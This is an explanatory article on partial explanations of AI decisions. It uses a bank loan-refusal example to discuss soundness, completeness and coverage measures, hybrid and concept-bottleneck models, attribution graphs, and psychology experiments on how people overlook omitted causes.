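# Partial explanations of AI decisions: what people infer about the part left unexplained

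## What it means to explain part of a decision

A partial explanation of an automated decision describes only some of what produced the decision, though everything it says may be true. Such explanations are common. Banks, employers, courts and online platforms use computer systems that outsiders can inspect only in part, and the explanations they give tend to cover the parts that can be inspected. Work on explaining software's decisions goes back at least to MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, and the field is now called explainable AI. Researchers have not settled whether people who receive a partial explanation become too sure of the steps it omits.

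In one example, a bank uses a secret statistical model to turn a loan applicant's records into a score. Under the bank's two published rules, the score must be at least 60 and debt payments must take up no more than 40% of income. The applicant has few debts but scores 52, so the bank refuses the loan. In its letter, the bank quotes both rules and gives the correct score but doesn't explain how the model produced it.

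The applicant is invented, but the arrangement is common. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system usually includes business rules, such as guard rails, blacklists and whitelists, as well as a predictive model.

The open part of a decision process consists of the steps that an outsider can inspect and check, which here are the two rules. Anyone with the letter can compare 52 with 60 and confirm that a refusal follows. The hidden part consists of the steps that an outsider cannot inspect because they are too complex, their owner keeps them secret, or nobody recorded them. Here the scoring is hidden, so the applicant cannot tell from the open part whether 52 was a reasonable score. If the bank had mistakenly fed somebody else's credit file into the model, the letter would still give the rules and the resulting score correctly.

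An explanation also has a scope, a word Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) use in *Explanation Navigator* for the limits on what a reader can validly infer from an explanation. The applicant can work out from the refusal letter whether the bank followed its own rules and whether a score of 60 would have been enough, but not why the score was 52 or whether paying off a credit card would raise it. Xuan and colleagues describe a similar limit in the feature-importance chart, a standard tool of explainable AI that ranks a model's inputs by how much each contributed to one prediction. A reader may understand the ranking and still wrongly conclude from it that increasing an input would improve the result, although the chart contains no information about what would happen if that input changed.

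The scope of an explanation can differ from the open part of the decision. If the bank published both rules but quoted only one in its letter, an outsider could check more than the letter explained.

### Soundness and completeness

An explanation can fall short by containing something false or by leaving something out. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) called the corresponding qualities soundness and completeness, terms they borrowed from formal logic. In logic, a deductive system is sound if every statement it can generate is true, and complete if it can generate every true statement. An explanation's soundness ("nothing but the truth") is the extent to which its contents are true of the system, and its completeness ("the whole truth") is how much of the system it describes.

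A designer can reduce an explanation's soundness or its completeness without reducing the other. Suppose a program adds up weighted features to reach its result, but its makers present this to users as a simple set of rules. The explanation is less sound because the program never used those rules. Or suppose a music recommender draws on fifteen listeners with tastes like the user's but displays only five of them. Everything it displays is true, but the explanation is less complete.

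By these definitions, the refusal letter is sound because it gives the bank's real rules and the applicant's real score. It is incomplete because it doesn't explain how the score was calculated from the applicant's records.

A letter that blames the applicant's unstable employment is false if the model doesn't use employment history. Martens and colleagues use almost exactly this case to illustrate an explanation that conflicts with the model. An applicant who found out could complain about the false statement, whereas an applicant with an accurate but partial letter has nothing to refute. If the second applicant forms a mistaken belief about the scoring model, the mistake lies in how they filled the gap, and correcting the letter's facts would not remove it.

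### Partial by stage, by case and by factor

An explanation can be partial in several ways. It is partial by stage when it covers some steps of a process and omits others, as the refusal letter does.

An explanation of decisions is partial by case when some people receive one and others do not. For example, a bank might explain its refusals but send successful applicants only the loan agreement. Cost can be a good reason to do this. Martens and colleagues imagine a credit card company that explains every transaction it does not flag as fraud. At one cent per explanation and 100 million transactions a day, the company would spend about a million dollars daily on explanations its customers do not want. But an outsider who sees only the explained refusals cannot detect unequal treatment, because that requires knowing whether the bank approved other people with the same records.

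An explanation is partial by factor when it names some causes of an outcome and leaves out others. Martens and colleagues again give an example from lending. A bank tells a woman that it would have approved her loan if she had had an income above $3,000, been in her job ten years longer and asked for $100,000 less. This is all true, but the bank intentionally does not tell her that it would also have approved the loan if she had been a man.

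One explanation can be partial in all of these ways at once, but some gaps are easier for a reader to spot than others. A careful reader of the refusal letter has a hint that a step is missing, because something must have produced the score of 52. Nothing in the woman's letter shows where the bank stopped listing causes.

### Faithfulness, overreliance and the reasoning of language models

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the process that produced the output. Many explanation tools are separate programs that run after the decision and are meant to show important aspects of what an opaque model did. They can produce a plausible account that doesn't match the model.

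Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Martens and colleagues give the example of a doctor who follows flawed treatment advice because its explanation agrees with what the doctor already believes. Overreliance is a human behaviour and has to be measured separately from faithfulness, which is a property of explanations, because a reader can overrely on a system whose explanations are perfectly faithful.

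Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have introduced a newer kind of explanation. Many of them write out working in ordinary language before they answer, and this text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but only experiments can establish how closely it matches that process. A reasoning summary is a shortened or rewritten version of the trace that a company shows users instead.

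Users of the main commercial models have generally seen only summaries of the models' reasoning. Current developer documentation shows that this practice continues, and that even the summary is often off by default. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, described the reasoning text they receive as a summary written by a different model from the one they are using. No setting returns the raw trace, a restriction Anthropic links to preventing misuse, and its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI also withholds its models' raw reasoning and supplies a summary only on request. Google's June 2026 documentation for its Gemini 2.5 and 3 models offered "thought summaries", also off by default, but directed developers to testing tools where they could view the full thinking process. Consumer apps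 may behave differently from these developer interfaces.

A reasoning summary is a partial explanation in two ways. It condenses the model's reasoning trace, which OpenAI says can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) for its models. And neither the summary nor the full trace shows the computation that generated the trace.

### The question in a form that can be tested

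Does explaining the open part of a decision make people more confident in the hidden part than they would be with no explanation, when they have no evidence that the hidden part works?

In a test of the loan case, researchers would show two groups of people the same refusal. One group would get a bare notice, and the other would get the letter with the rules and the score. Neither group would be told how well the scoring model predicts who repays. Both would then estimate how often the model scores a reliable borrower too low. If the group with the letter gave lower estimates, then explaining the two rules would have increased people's trust in a model that the rules do not describe.

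The letter could also make readers warier, because it reveals a secret score that someone given a bare refusal might never have suspected. If confidence did rise, that would not necessarily be an error. A bank that applies its published rules correctly is perhaps a little more likely to have built its model with care, so readers would have weak evidence for their confidence. To show that the confidence is excessive, an experimenter would have to compare it with the model's real accuracy. A stronger design would vary that accuracy and test whether people are as confident in a bad hidden model as in a good one.

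Few measurements are this specific. A common one is trust in the system as a whole. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of the company's People + AI Guidebook for designers, defines trust as the willingness to take a risk in the expectation of a benefit. It lists three factors that contribute to trust: the product's ability to do the job, its reliability, and the user's belief that the other party wants to do them good. An explanation could affect any of these. Our applicant might trust the bank more because it published its limits, but not think any better of the scoring model. The guidebook's goal is calibrated trust, in which people know when to go along with a prediction and when to use their own judgement. For the loan, the applicant would trust the rules, which they have checked, and withhold judgement on the score.

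Another common measurement is whether people accept the system's answer, but people may accept it for reasons unrelated to their opinion of the system. An applicant may not contest a refusal because an appeal would take weeks, and a loan officer may follow a recommendation because the bank expects it, though either could privately think the scoring model is poor. Changes in trust or acceptance are therefore evidence of what people believe about the unexplained part only on the assumption that those beliefs caused the changes.

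### The case for selective explanation

People who defend partial explanations begin by observing that almost all everyday explanations are partial. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review that draws on philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, Miller (2018) reports that people rarely, if ever, expect to hear the complete cause of an event. One of the review's examples is a story about a fatal car accident that contains, in a few paragraphs, more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the death. Someone explaining the accident picks out one or two of them.

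When people pick causes, they usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and they favour causes that were unusual. Faulty seals explain the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 better than the oxygen in the atmosphere does, because oxygen is present at every launch. By this standard, the refusal letter is a fairly good explanation, because the applicant wants to know why the bank refused instead of approving, and the score below 60 made the difference.

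Kulesza and colleagues warn that full explanations also take up users' limited attention, although the fullest explanations in their own small experiment overloaded people less than the researchers had expected. Martens and colleagues imagine a credit officer who receives technical scores for the 20 most important features, cannot make sense of them, and ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending. They also imagine a rejected applicant who receives a list of 100 features, when all the applicant needed to know was that another $200 of income would have secured the loan.

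Those examples are hypothetical, but Miller reviews experiments on a related effect. Researchers told participants that a student named David studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and asked them to predict his grades. When the researchers added irrelevant facts about David, these diluted the effect of his study hours, and the predictions became less extreme in both directions.

Google PAIR's guidebook advises designers that "the best explanation is likely a partial one." PAIR recommends explaining what affects trust and decisions, and says designers may leave out whatever is unknown, highly complex or not useful. For example, a plant-identification app can state that it uses colour, leaf shape and other factors. PAIR also warns against explanations that would expose private data or proprietary techniques. It makes an exception for software that a government uses to sentence criminals, where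 it would be reasonable to expect an explanation detailed enough for a third party to replicate the results. Lending calls for a level of detail somewhere between these two cases. Martens and colleagues place credit scoring among the high-risk uses that require much more from an explanation than targeted advertising does.

The defence is strongest when the explainer leaves things out because the listener does not need them. Miller relies on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Listeners expect this. In a follow-up to the David experiment, the researchers told some participants that the facts came from a random draw, and the irrelevant facts lost their influence. Without being told this, people had apparently taken a fact's inclusion as a sign that it was relevant.

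People would naturally take a fact's absence from an explanation as a sign that it was not useful, though the experiment did not test this. That inference would be wrong for the loan letter. The bank omits the scoring because it is secret, and perhaps because nobody could summarise it, but the scoring matters more to the applicant than anything else in the process. "Not useful" is only one of the guidebook's three grounds for omission, and a reader cannot tell from the letter which applied. Miller advises designers to consider what people could infer from an explanation, correctly or incorrectly, beyond what it states.

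## Measuring how much of a decision an explanation covers

The bank in the loan example could warn applicants about the gap in its letter by putting a number on it. For AI systems, researchers have proposed several measures of coverage, which is how much of a decision, or of a set of decisions, an explanation accounts for. The bank would get very different results depending on whether it counted steps, refusals or applicants.

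### Three figures for one bank

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The bank approves 700 of them and refuses 300, on these grounds:

| Outcome | Applicants | Does the debt rule settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 700 | No |
| Refused on the score alone | 240 | No |
| Refused on the debt rule alone | 30 | Yes |
| Refused on both | 30 | Yes |

The process has three steps. A model calculates the score, the bank compares the score with 60, and the bank compares debt payments with income. Only the first step is secret, so the bank could truthfully say that it publishes two steps out of three, or 67% of its process.

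An outsider who knows everyone's income and debts, but nobody's score, can be certain that the bank will refuse the 60 people who break the debt rule, including the 30 who would also have failed on the score. By this count, the open part settles 60 of the 300 refusals, or 20%, and the other 240 depended entirely on the score.

The figure falls further when approvals are counted as well. Applicants who broke the debt rule were refused, but those who kept to it also needed a score of at least 60 to be approved. The open part therefore determines none of the 700 approvals, and only 60 of all 1,000 decisions, or 6%.

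All of these figures are true, but the 67% misleads because it counts every step equally, although some steps settle far more decisions than others. Nobody can apply the rule that the score must reach 60 without a number from the secret model, so publishing that rule doubles the number of open steps without letting an outsider predict one more decision. If the bank also published two rules that all 1,000 applicants already meet, such as being an adult and living in the country, four steps out of five, or 80%, would be open, and the open part would still settle 6% of decisions.

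Whether to use 20% or 6% depends on the question. A regulator who asks whether refused applicants can check the grounds for their refusal would use 20%. Checking whether the bank treats similar people alike means looking at approvals too, so 6% is the relevant figure.

### Sending some cases to a readable model

Some designers build coverage into the system. In a hybrid model, an interpretable model (one simple enough for a person to follow) decides some cases and a black box decides the rest. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) defines the transparency of such a system as the share of cases that the interpretable model processes, which ranges from zero for a black box alone to one for an interpretable model alone.

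One of their two versions routes cases with two short sets of rules. If a case satisfies any rule in the positive set, the answer is yes. If not, but it satisfies a rule in the negative set, the answer is no. A case that matches no rule goes to the black box. Because the same rules both route and decide cases, an outsider can work out which route a case took. The training procedure looks for rules that make few errors, contain few conditions and catch as many cases as possible. It needs the black box's predictions but no knowledge of how the black box works, so a company can keep its model secret even from a partner that builds the rules.

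A lender might use a positive rule to approve anyone with a high income and no missed payments in ten years. For those applicants, the rule would be the whole reason for the decision. Applicants whom the system sent to the black box would have no such explanation, so the explanations would be partial by case.

Wang and Lin expect this to work because a black box can be the most accurate model overall without being the most accurate for every kind of case. In *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023) investigated whether there is a best share of cases to send to the simple model. They derived an upper bound on the probability that a hybrid trained on a limited number of examples exceeds a given error rate on new cases. In their worked example, the simple models were decision trees with three yes-or-no questions, chosen from 200 possible features. About 3 × 10<sup>18</sup>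 such trees are possible, and the black box came from a family many times larger.

The bound was tightest at an intermediate level of transparency, called the "sweet spot". A very flexible black box needs many examples, or it will fit chance patterns in its training data. Enlarging the family of black boxes therefore moved the sweet spot towards lower transparency, where more cases go to the black box. More training data moved it towards higher transparency, because the black box could then learn enough from a smaller share of the cases.

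Ferry and colleagues warn that the bound is loose and practitioners have to find the best share for a real system by experiment. The proof also assumes that some hybrid in the family makes no errors. Their experiments are more useful evidence for a lender. In them, partly transparent hybrids performed as well as the black box alone, and sometimes better.

The loan process is a staged pipeline, not a hybrid. The bank scores all 1,000 applicants, including the 60 whom the debt rule would exclude anyway, so every case goes through the hidden model and the transparency is, strictly speaking, zero. If the bank checked debts first and scored only the people who passed, it would refuse the same 300 applicants, but the process would be a hybrid with a transparency of 6%. Transparency depends on how a system is organised, so two systems that make the same decisions can differ in it. Ferry and colleagues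 illustrate this with four hybrids that give identical answers to every input but send different regions of cases to the simple model.

A high transparency figure can also overstate how much a system explains to the people who most need an explanation. The interpretable model handles the cases where it can match the black box, which tend to be the clear-cut ones. Wang and Lin describe their rules as covering "certainly positive" and "certainly negative" instances. A lender with a transparency of 80% might explain every obvious decision in full and none of the close ones, which applicants have more reason to dispute.

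### When information bypasses the named concepts

A hybrid system sends each case down either a readable route or an unreadable one. In some other systems, both routes contribute to the same decision, so it is harder to tell how much each contributed.

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, then uses only those concepts to reach its answer. It might label a photo "cat" because it detected whiskers and a tail. Designers can seldom list every concept a task requires, so these models are usually less accurate than black boxes. Designers can add a side channel, an extra connection that carries unnamed information from the photo to the final step. This improves accuracy, but whiskers and a tail may then explain only part of the answer, or none of it.

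Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure the dependence by switching the side channel off. They run the model twice on each case. The first run is normal, and in the second they replace the contents of the side channel with something that does not vary from case to case, such as its average over the training data. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the proportion of cases in which the two runs agree:

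SIS = cases with the same answer in both runs ÷ all cases

A score of 1 means that switching off the side channel never changed the answer. Because the score is a simple proportion, its sampling error is easy to bound. With 1,000 test cases, the inequality that Debot and Marra use puts the true score within about 4.3 percentage points of the measured one, at 95% confidence. (Their own example gives a margin of 2 points, which does not follow from the formula.)

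The researchers tested several published designs on 200,000 photos of celebrities, with labels such as blond hair and beard, and on pairs of handwritten digits that the models had to add. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on the digit task, where the named concepts are the digits themselves and so contain everything the sum requires. Some of these models had a final step flexible enough to do the addition from those concepts, but they still relied on the side channel.

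Debot and Marra then added a training penalty for disagreement between the two runs, which made the models much less dependent on the side channel. In one simple model that predicts whether a celebrity looks young, many of the largest weights had belonged to unnamed units. After training with the penalty, the large weights belonged to concepts such as grey hair. In this case the penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, from 84.94% to 84.75% for the best model of this type.

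Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a blunter method, dropping the side channel at random during training so that the model learns to predict without it. In their design, the channel mainly helped with categories that the concepts alone could not predict, as a designer would want. When Debot and Marra tried a version of this method on one of their own models, it raised the score less than the penalty did.

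Simplifying the visible step can move more of the computation into the hidden part of the model. A weighted sum is among the easiest final steps to read, but it can't express some rules, such as answering yes when exactly one of two concepts is present. A model with this final step can still answer correctly if it combines the concepts elsewhere and passes the result through the side channel. It then depends on the side channel even though the two named concepts contain all the information it needs.

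For this reason, Debot and Marra criticise an earlier measure by Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, which estimates how much of the relevant information is present in the concepts. They describe a model that puts zero weight on every concept and all its weight on the side channel. If the concepts contain everything relevant to the task, the earlier measure gives this model a perfect score of 1, even though inspecting its weights would reveal nothing about how the concepts affect the answer.

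The switch-off test gives another figure for the bank, and it depends heavily on what replaces the hidden part. If every applicant received a passing score, the bank would still approve the same 700 people and refuse the 60 with too much debt. Only the 240 refused on the score alone would get a different decision, so 76% of decisions would stay the same. If every applicant received a failing score, the bank would refuse everybody, and only the 300 existing refusals, or 30%, would stay the same. The figure also depends on how common each outcome is. The bank approves most people, so a constant pass agrees with most of its decisions even though it contains no information about any applicant. An executive could correctly say that 76% of decisions would be the same without the scoring model, and a critic could correctly reply that outsiders can settle only 6% without it.

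### Error nodes in attribution graphs

The designers of a concept bottleneck model choose its concepts in advance, but researchers who study large language models have to find readable units in a system that wasn't designed to have them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Anthropic that trains a second, more readable model to imitate part of a language model. The second model's units are called features, and many respond to something a person can recognise, such as the word "digital" or a mention of a celebrity.

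The researchers then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Arrows run from the words of the prompt, through features, to the next word the model produces. A small research model continued "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The graph for this prompt has one path from the name to features related to basketball, and another from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. Both paths make "basketball" more likely.

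When run on its own, the best imitation of that research model chose the same next word as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. To make a graph match the original exactly, the researchers calculate the imitation's errors and add corrections for them. Each correction appears in the graph as an error node. Arrows lead out of an error node to later features and to the output, but none lead in, because the method does not identify what produced the error. A reader can therefore see where the gaps are and how much influence passes through them. In the lending example, the bank gave the woman no such sign that its list of reasons left out her sex.

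Two scores summarise the gaps. For the completeness score, researchers calculate what share of the combined strength of the arrows into each node comes from features or prompt words rather than error nodes. They then average these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. For the replacement score, they trace influence all the way back from the output and calculate what share of it comes from the words of the prompt.

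The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score because the explained shares multiply along a path. Take a graph where 80% of the influence on the output comes from features and 20% from error nodes. Those features get 80% of their input from prompt words and 20% from error nodes. Every node has 80% of its input accounted for, so the completeness score is 0.80. But the researchers can trace only 80% of 80% of the influence back to the prompt, so the replacement score is 0.64. Another stage with the same split would reduce it to 0.51.

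Real graphs have similar gaps between the two scores. One example from Ameisen and colleagues has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. For the same prompt, another type of replacement model, which tends to produce longer paths, scored 0.78 and 0.37. Someone who saw only the completeness scores would think the two methods were nearly equal. In *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, simplified graphs for two standard problems about capital cities averaged 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement.

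People rarely look at a whole graph, which can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential nodes and count whatever they remove as error. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. Their default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a stricter one left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58. The diagrams in the paper are simpler still. They show what the researchers find most noteworthy and leave out parts that are "boring" but necessary, such as features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem. The researchers deliberately do not score these diagrams, so the version most readers will look at has no coverage figure.

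Some omissions do not affect the scores. Language models use a mechanism called attention to determine how much information moves from each earlier word to a later one. The tracing method takes the attention pattern as given, so its graphs include the information that moved but not why it moved, and no error node stands for the missing reason. In one example, the model was given the letter N and correctly completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG". The word "National" had minimal influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mattered mainly by directing attention, in which case the graph omits most of its effect.

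A graph with a good score may still be wrong about the part it covers, since the imitation might reach the same output by a different process. The researchers tested for this by suppressing a feature in the original model and checking whether later features changed as the graph predicted. Across pairs of features, predicted influence and measured effect had a rank correlation of 0.72, which is good but far from perfect. They also made matching changes in the original model and in the version used to build the graph. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably in the layers after that.

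In a companion paper about Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the team reported that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried. That fraction is the researchers' own judgement of how often they learned something. It cannot be compared with a completeness score, because a graph might account for most of the influence on an output and still be too complicated for anyone to understand.

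Anthropic's interpretability team has since stopped aiming mainly at a full understanding of models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on 3 December that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. The team now puts more effort into research that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because models' written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what they do. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" by a team at Google DeepMind.

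In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a newer Anthropic tool that trains one model to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences and another to rebuild the activity from those sentences. How closely the rebuilt activity matches the original is a rough measure of coverage, because it reflects how much information survives the translation. The explanations became more informative over training, but the training does not explicitly reward them for being faithful, so a close match does not guarantee that every statement in the text is true.

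*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the AI company Goodfire, disputes that language models are so hard to read. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood (the count treats the two directions of a neuron's activity separately). These percentages describe individual neurons, so someone could know what almost every neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of them combined to produce a particular answer. Cammarata cautions that the percentages are rough and depend on thresholds, such as how weak a response has to be before the auditor ignores it.

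### The part outside the figure

Even an accurate and very high coverage figure would not show that the uncovered part is unimportant. Suppose the bank now publishes a breakdown that accounts for 97 points of its 100-point score, and the last three depend on the applicant's postcode. The postcode makes no difference to somebody who gets 40 or 90 points from the published factors, but it can decide whether somebody who gets 57, 58 or 59 receives a loan. If the bank were using postcodes to avoid certain neighbourhoods, all of the discrimination would lie in the 3% it left out. An attribution graph could likewise have the decisive consideration inside a small error node.

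A low figure can be just as uninformative about an individual. The open part of the original loan process settles only 6% of decisions, but for each of the 30 people refused on the debt rule alone, the published rule is the entire reason, and they can check it against their own payslips and bank statements.

Coverage figures also don't measure what readers infer from an explanation. Two people could read the same letter from the bank and form opposite opinions of the scoring model, and the coverage would be 6% for both. If the bank printed a coverage figure on the letter, the effect would probably depend on which figure it chose. "We publish 67% of our process" sounds far more reassuring than "you can check 6% of our decisions without our secret score". To find out what people believe about the missing part, researchers have to vary what an explanation omits and then ask them.

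## Experiments on whether people notice what is missing

Engineers use diagrams called fault trees to show how a system can fail. In the 1970s, analysts needed them to assess nuclear power because the technology was too new for anyone to estimate the risk of a serious accident from experience. Critics worried that an analyst who overlooked a cause would underestimate the danger. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people who read such a diagram notice that large parts of it are missing. The experiment did not involve AI, so participants' opinions of computers could not affect their answers.

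### The car that won't start

The researchers used a familiar problem, a car that won't start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the study again. The full diagram had six main branches, each covering one kind of cause, and a seventh category called "all other problems". One group of students saw the full diagram. Another saw it without the branches for starting, ignition and mischief, and a third saw it without the branches for the battery, fuel and other engine problems.

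Each student estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures were due to each cause on the sheet, with the estimates totaling 100. The sheet included a line for all other problems because, as the instructions warned, the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

Students with the full diagram attributed 39% of failures to starting, ignition and mischief, and another 7.8% to "all other problems". Leaving those three branches out of the diagram does not change how often they cause failures, so students who did not see them should have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put 14% there.

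| Cause | Full diagram (93 students) | Without starting, ignition and mischief (29 students) | Without battery, fuel and engine (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | 7.3% |
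| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| *Expected share for "all other"* | | *46.8%* | *61.1%* |

People attributed most of the failures from the omitted causes to the causes still listed. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened diagram also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start for any reason than people who saw the full one. This result is the most relevant to the bank's letter, because a shorter list of causes made the whole system seem more reliable.

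The expected shares come from the other students' estimates, not from garage records, so the experiment shows that people were inconsistent but not which group was closer to the truth. The students with the full diagram may have given too much weight to minor causes because they saw them listed. Some evidence for this is that people attributed about 30% more failures to the same problems when the researchers split one branch into two.

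The researchers then repeated the study with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. The 13 mechanics who saw the full diagram put 6% of failures under "all other problems". Another 16 saw the diagram without the starting, ignition and mischief branches and put 21.5% there. The share would have been 44.1% if they had fully accounted for the missing branches. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, but the mechanics did somewhat better than that suggests. They moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with about 16% for students who had the same branches missing, though the groups of mechanics were small.

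Leaving out detail had much less effect than leaving out a branch. The estimates hardly changed when the researchers varied how much appeared under each heading, and people could judge from a branch's name alone how troublesome it would look in full. The letter that conceals the role of the woman's sex leaves out a whole branch, but the refusal letter names the score and leaves out only detail, so an applicant might still give the scoring roughly its proper weight.

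### Why people undercount what they cannot see

One possible explanation for the effect is availability, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. Students who see nothing about ignition may not think of ignition faults. Another possible explanation is ambiguity, because some faults could belong under several headings. Someone who thinks of a loose cable but sees no branch for the starting system might count it as a battery problem.

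A third explanation is that the students may have assumed a competent author would include the important causes, so anything missing had to be rare. Grice's account of cooperative speakers predicts this inference, and it would be a reasonable use of the evidence.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate these explanations. They varied how credible the diagram's cover story was, to see whether people relied on the author's judgement. They separately observed which causes people could think of and how they sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad threat to people's estimates, and ambiguous causes or categories added to the problem. Participants had definite ideas about what a credible fault tree should contain, but the researchers could not trace any of the undercounting to credibility.

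If the same holds for loan letters, even an applicant who distrusts the bank could overlook what its letter left out, because distrust doesn't bring any particular missing cause to mind.

### Confidence with half the facts

Fischhoff and colleagues asked people how often things happen, so their results don't show how sure people were of their answers. According to consumer research discussed in *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, a shopper who knows only a few of a product's important features should, in principle, form a moderate opinion and hold it with little confidence. Researchers in that field use the term "omission neglect" for the failure to allow for missing information.

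Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, measured confidence directly. They recruited 1,261 people in the United States to read about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could stay where it was and hope for rain, or merge with another school. One group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. The others read the neutral fact and the three arguments for only one side.

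People given about half the information considered it just as adequate, and felt just as competent to decide, as people given all of it. Those who read only the case for merging were 33 percentage points more likely than the fully informed group to recommend a merger, and those who read only the case against it were 32 points less likely. The half-informed readers were also more confident in their recommendations, at 71 out of 100, compared with 65 for the fully informed group.

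That difference in confidence was an exploratory finding, and the amount of information may not have caused it. The shorter articles were also one-sided, so their readers had no conflicting arguments to weigh. A fairer test of the effect of quantity would remove arguments from both sides equally. One-sided information may be more realistic in the loan case, though, because a bank that chooses what to put in its letter is unlikely to include facts that count against its own model.

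The researchers also gave some of the half-informed readers the remaining arguments. They had expected these people to keep their first opinions, and about two-thirds did. But enough changed their minds that the group as a whole recommended merging about as often as those who had read everything from the start. Average confidence fell from 71 to 67. The readers could use the missing arguments once they had them, but they had not been less confident in their first decision because those arguments were missing.

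### What makes an explanation seem complete

Some explanations strike people as incomplete, partly because of their structure. Korman and Khemlani (2018), in *How people detect incomplete explanations*, start from the philosophical point that any causal explanation could be extended. If being outside made someone breathe in pollen, and the pollen made them sneeze, one can still ask why they were outside. People nevertheless judge some explanations to be more complete than others.

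Korman and Khemlani propose that people find an explanation complete when they can picture it as a single sequence of events. In the pollen story, one thing leads to another. "Being outside caused sneezing, and having a cold caused sneezing" gives two causes with no link between them, so people have to keep two possibilities in mind. They have the same difficulty when one cause has two unconnected effects.

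To test the idea, the researchers asked people to imagine they were teachers and rate students' explanations from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete). The explanations described invented things, such as a factory device called a Zindo that narrows an aperture, so participants could not draw on what they already knew. In the second of two experiments, which had 50 participants, explanations that described a causal chain averaged 3.26, compared with 2.83 for those with two separate causes and 2.64 for those with two separate effects.

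Two-step chains also scored highest in the first experiment, at 3.56. Single-step explanations of the form "A caused C" averaged only 2.71, even though they are also easy to picture as one sequence. Adding an intermediate step apparently made an explanation seem more complete.

A bank could write, "Your credit history lowered your score, and your low score caused the refusal." Based on Korman and Khemlani's results, readers should find this causal chain more complete than "Your low score caused the refusal." The extra step adds information, but it doesn't explain how the model turned the history into a score. A letter that gave two independent reasons for a refusal might seem less complete than the chain, even if it covered more of the decision.

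These ratings do not show that people can detect real omissions, because the researchers did not remove a known step from a working mechanism and check whether anyone noticed. In the second experiment, even the chains scored only slightly above the middle of the scale, so participants were far from convinced that they had heard everything.

People also misjudge how complete their own understanding is. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a series of experiments by Rozenblit and Keil (2002). Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale running from shallow to deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. For four of the items, they explained step by step how each one worked, answered a question that required real knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

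Participants rated their understanding of mechanisms lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers found it in children and experts.

People may be answering an easier question than the one the researcher asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) suggests that they confuse knowing what a device does, or how to operate it, with knowing how its parts produce the result. Everyday English adds to this confusion, because someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works.

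A loan applicant could make a similar substitution. The refusal letter tells them what the score is for and what number they needed, and that may feel like knowing how the scoring works. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) raises the related possibility that people who respect a source may mistake its shallow explanations for deep ones. Rozenblit and Keil's experiments don't settle either point. Their participants rated their own knowledge of everyday objects such as zips, and finding that they couldn't explain an object gave them no reason to trust it less.

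### Silence as bad news

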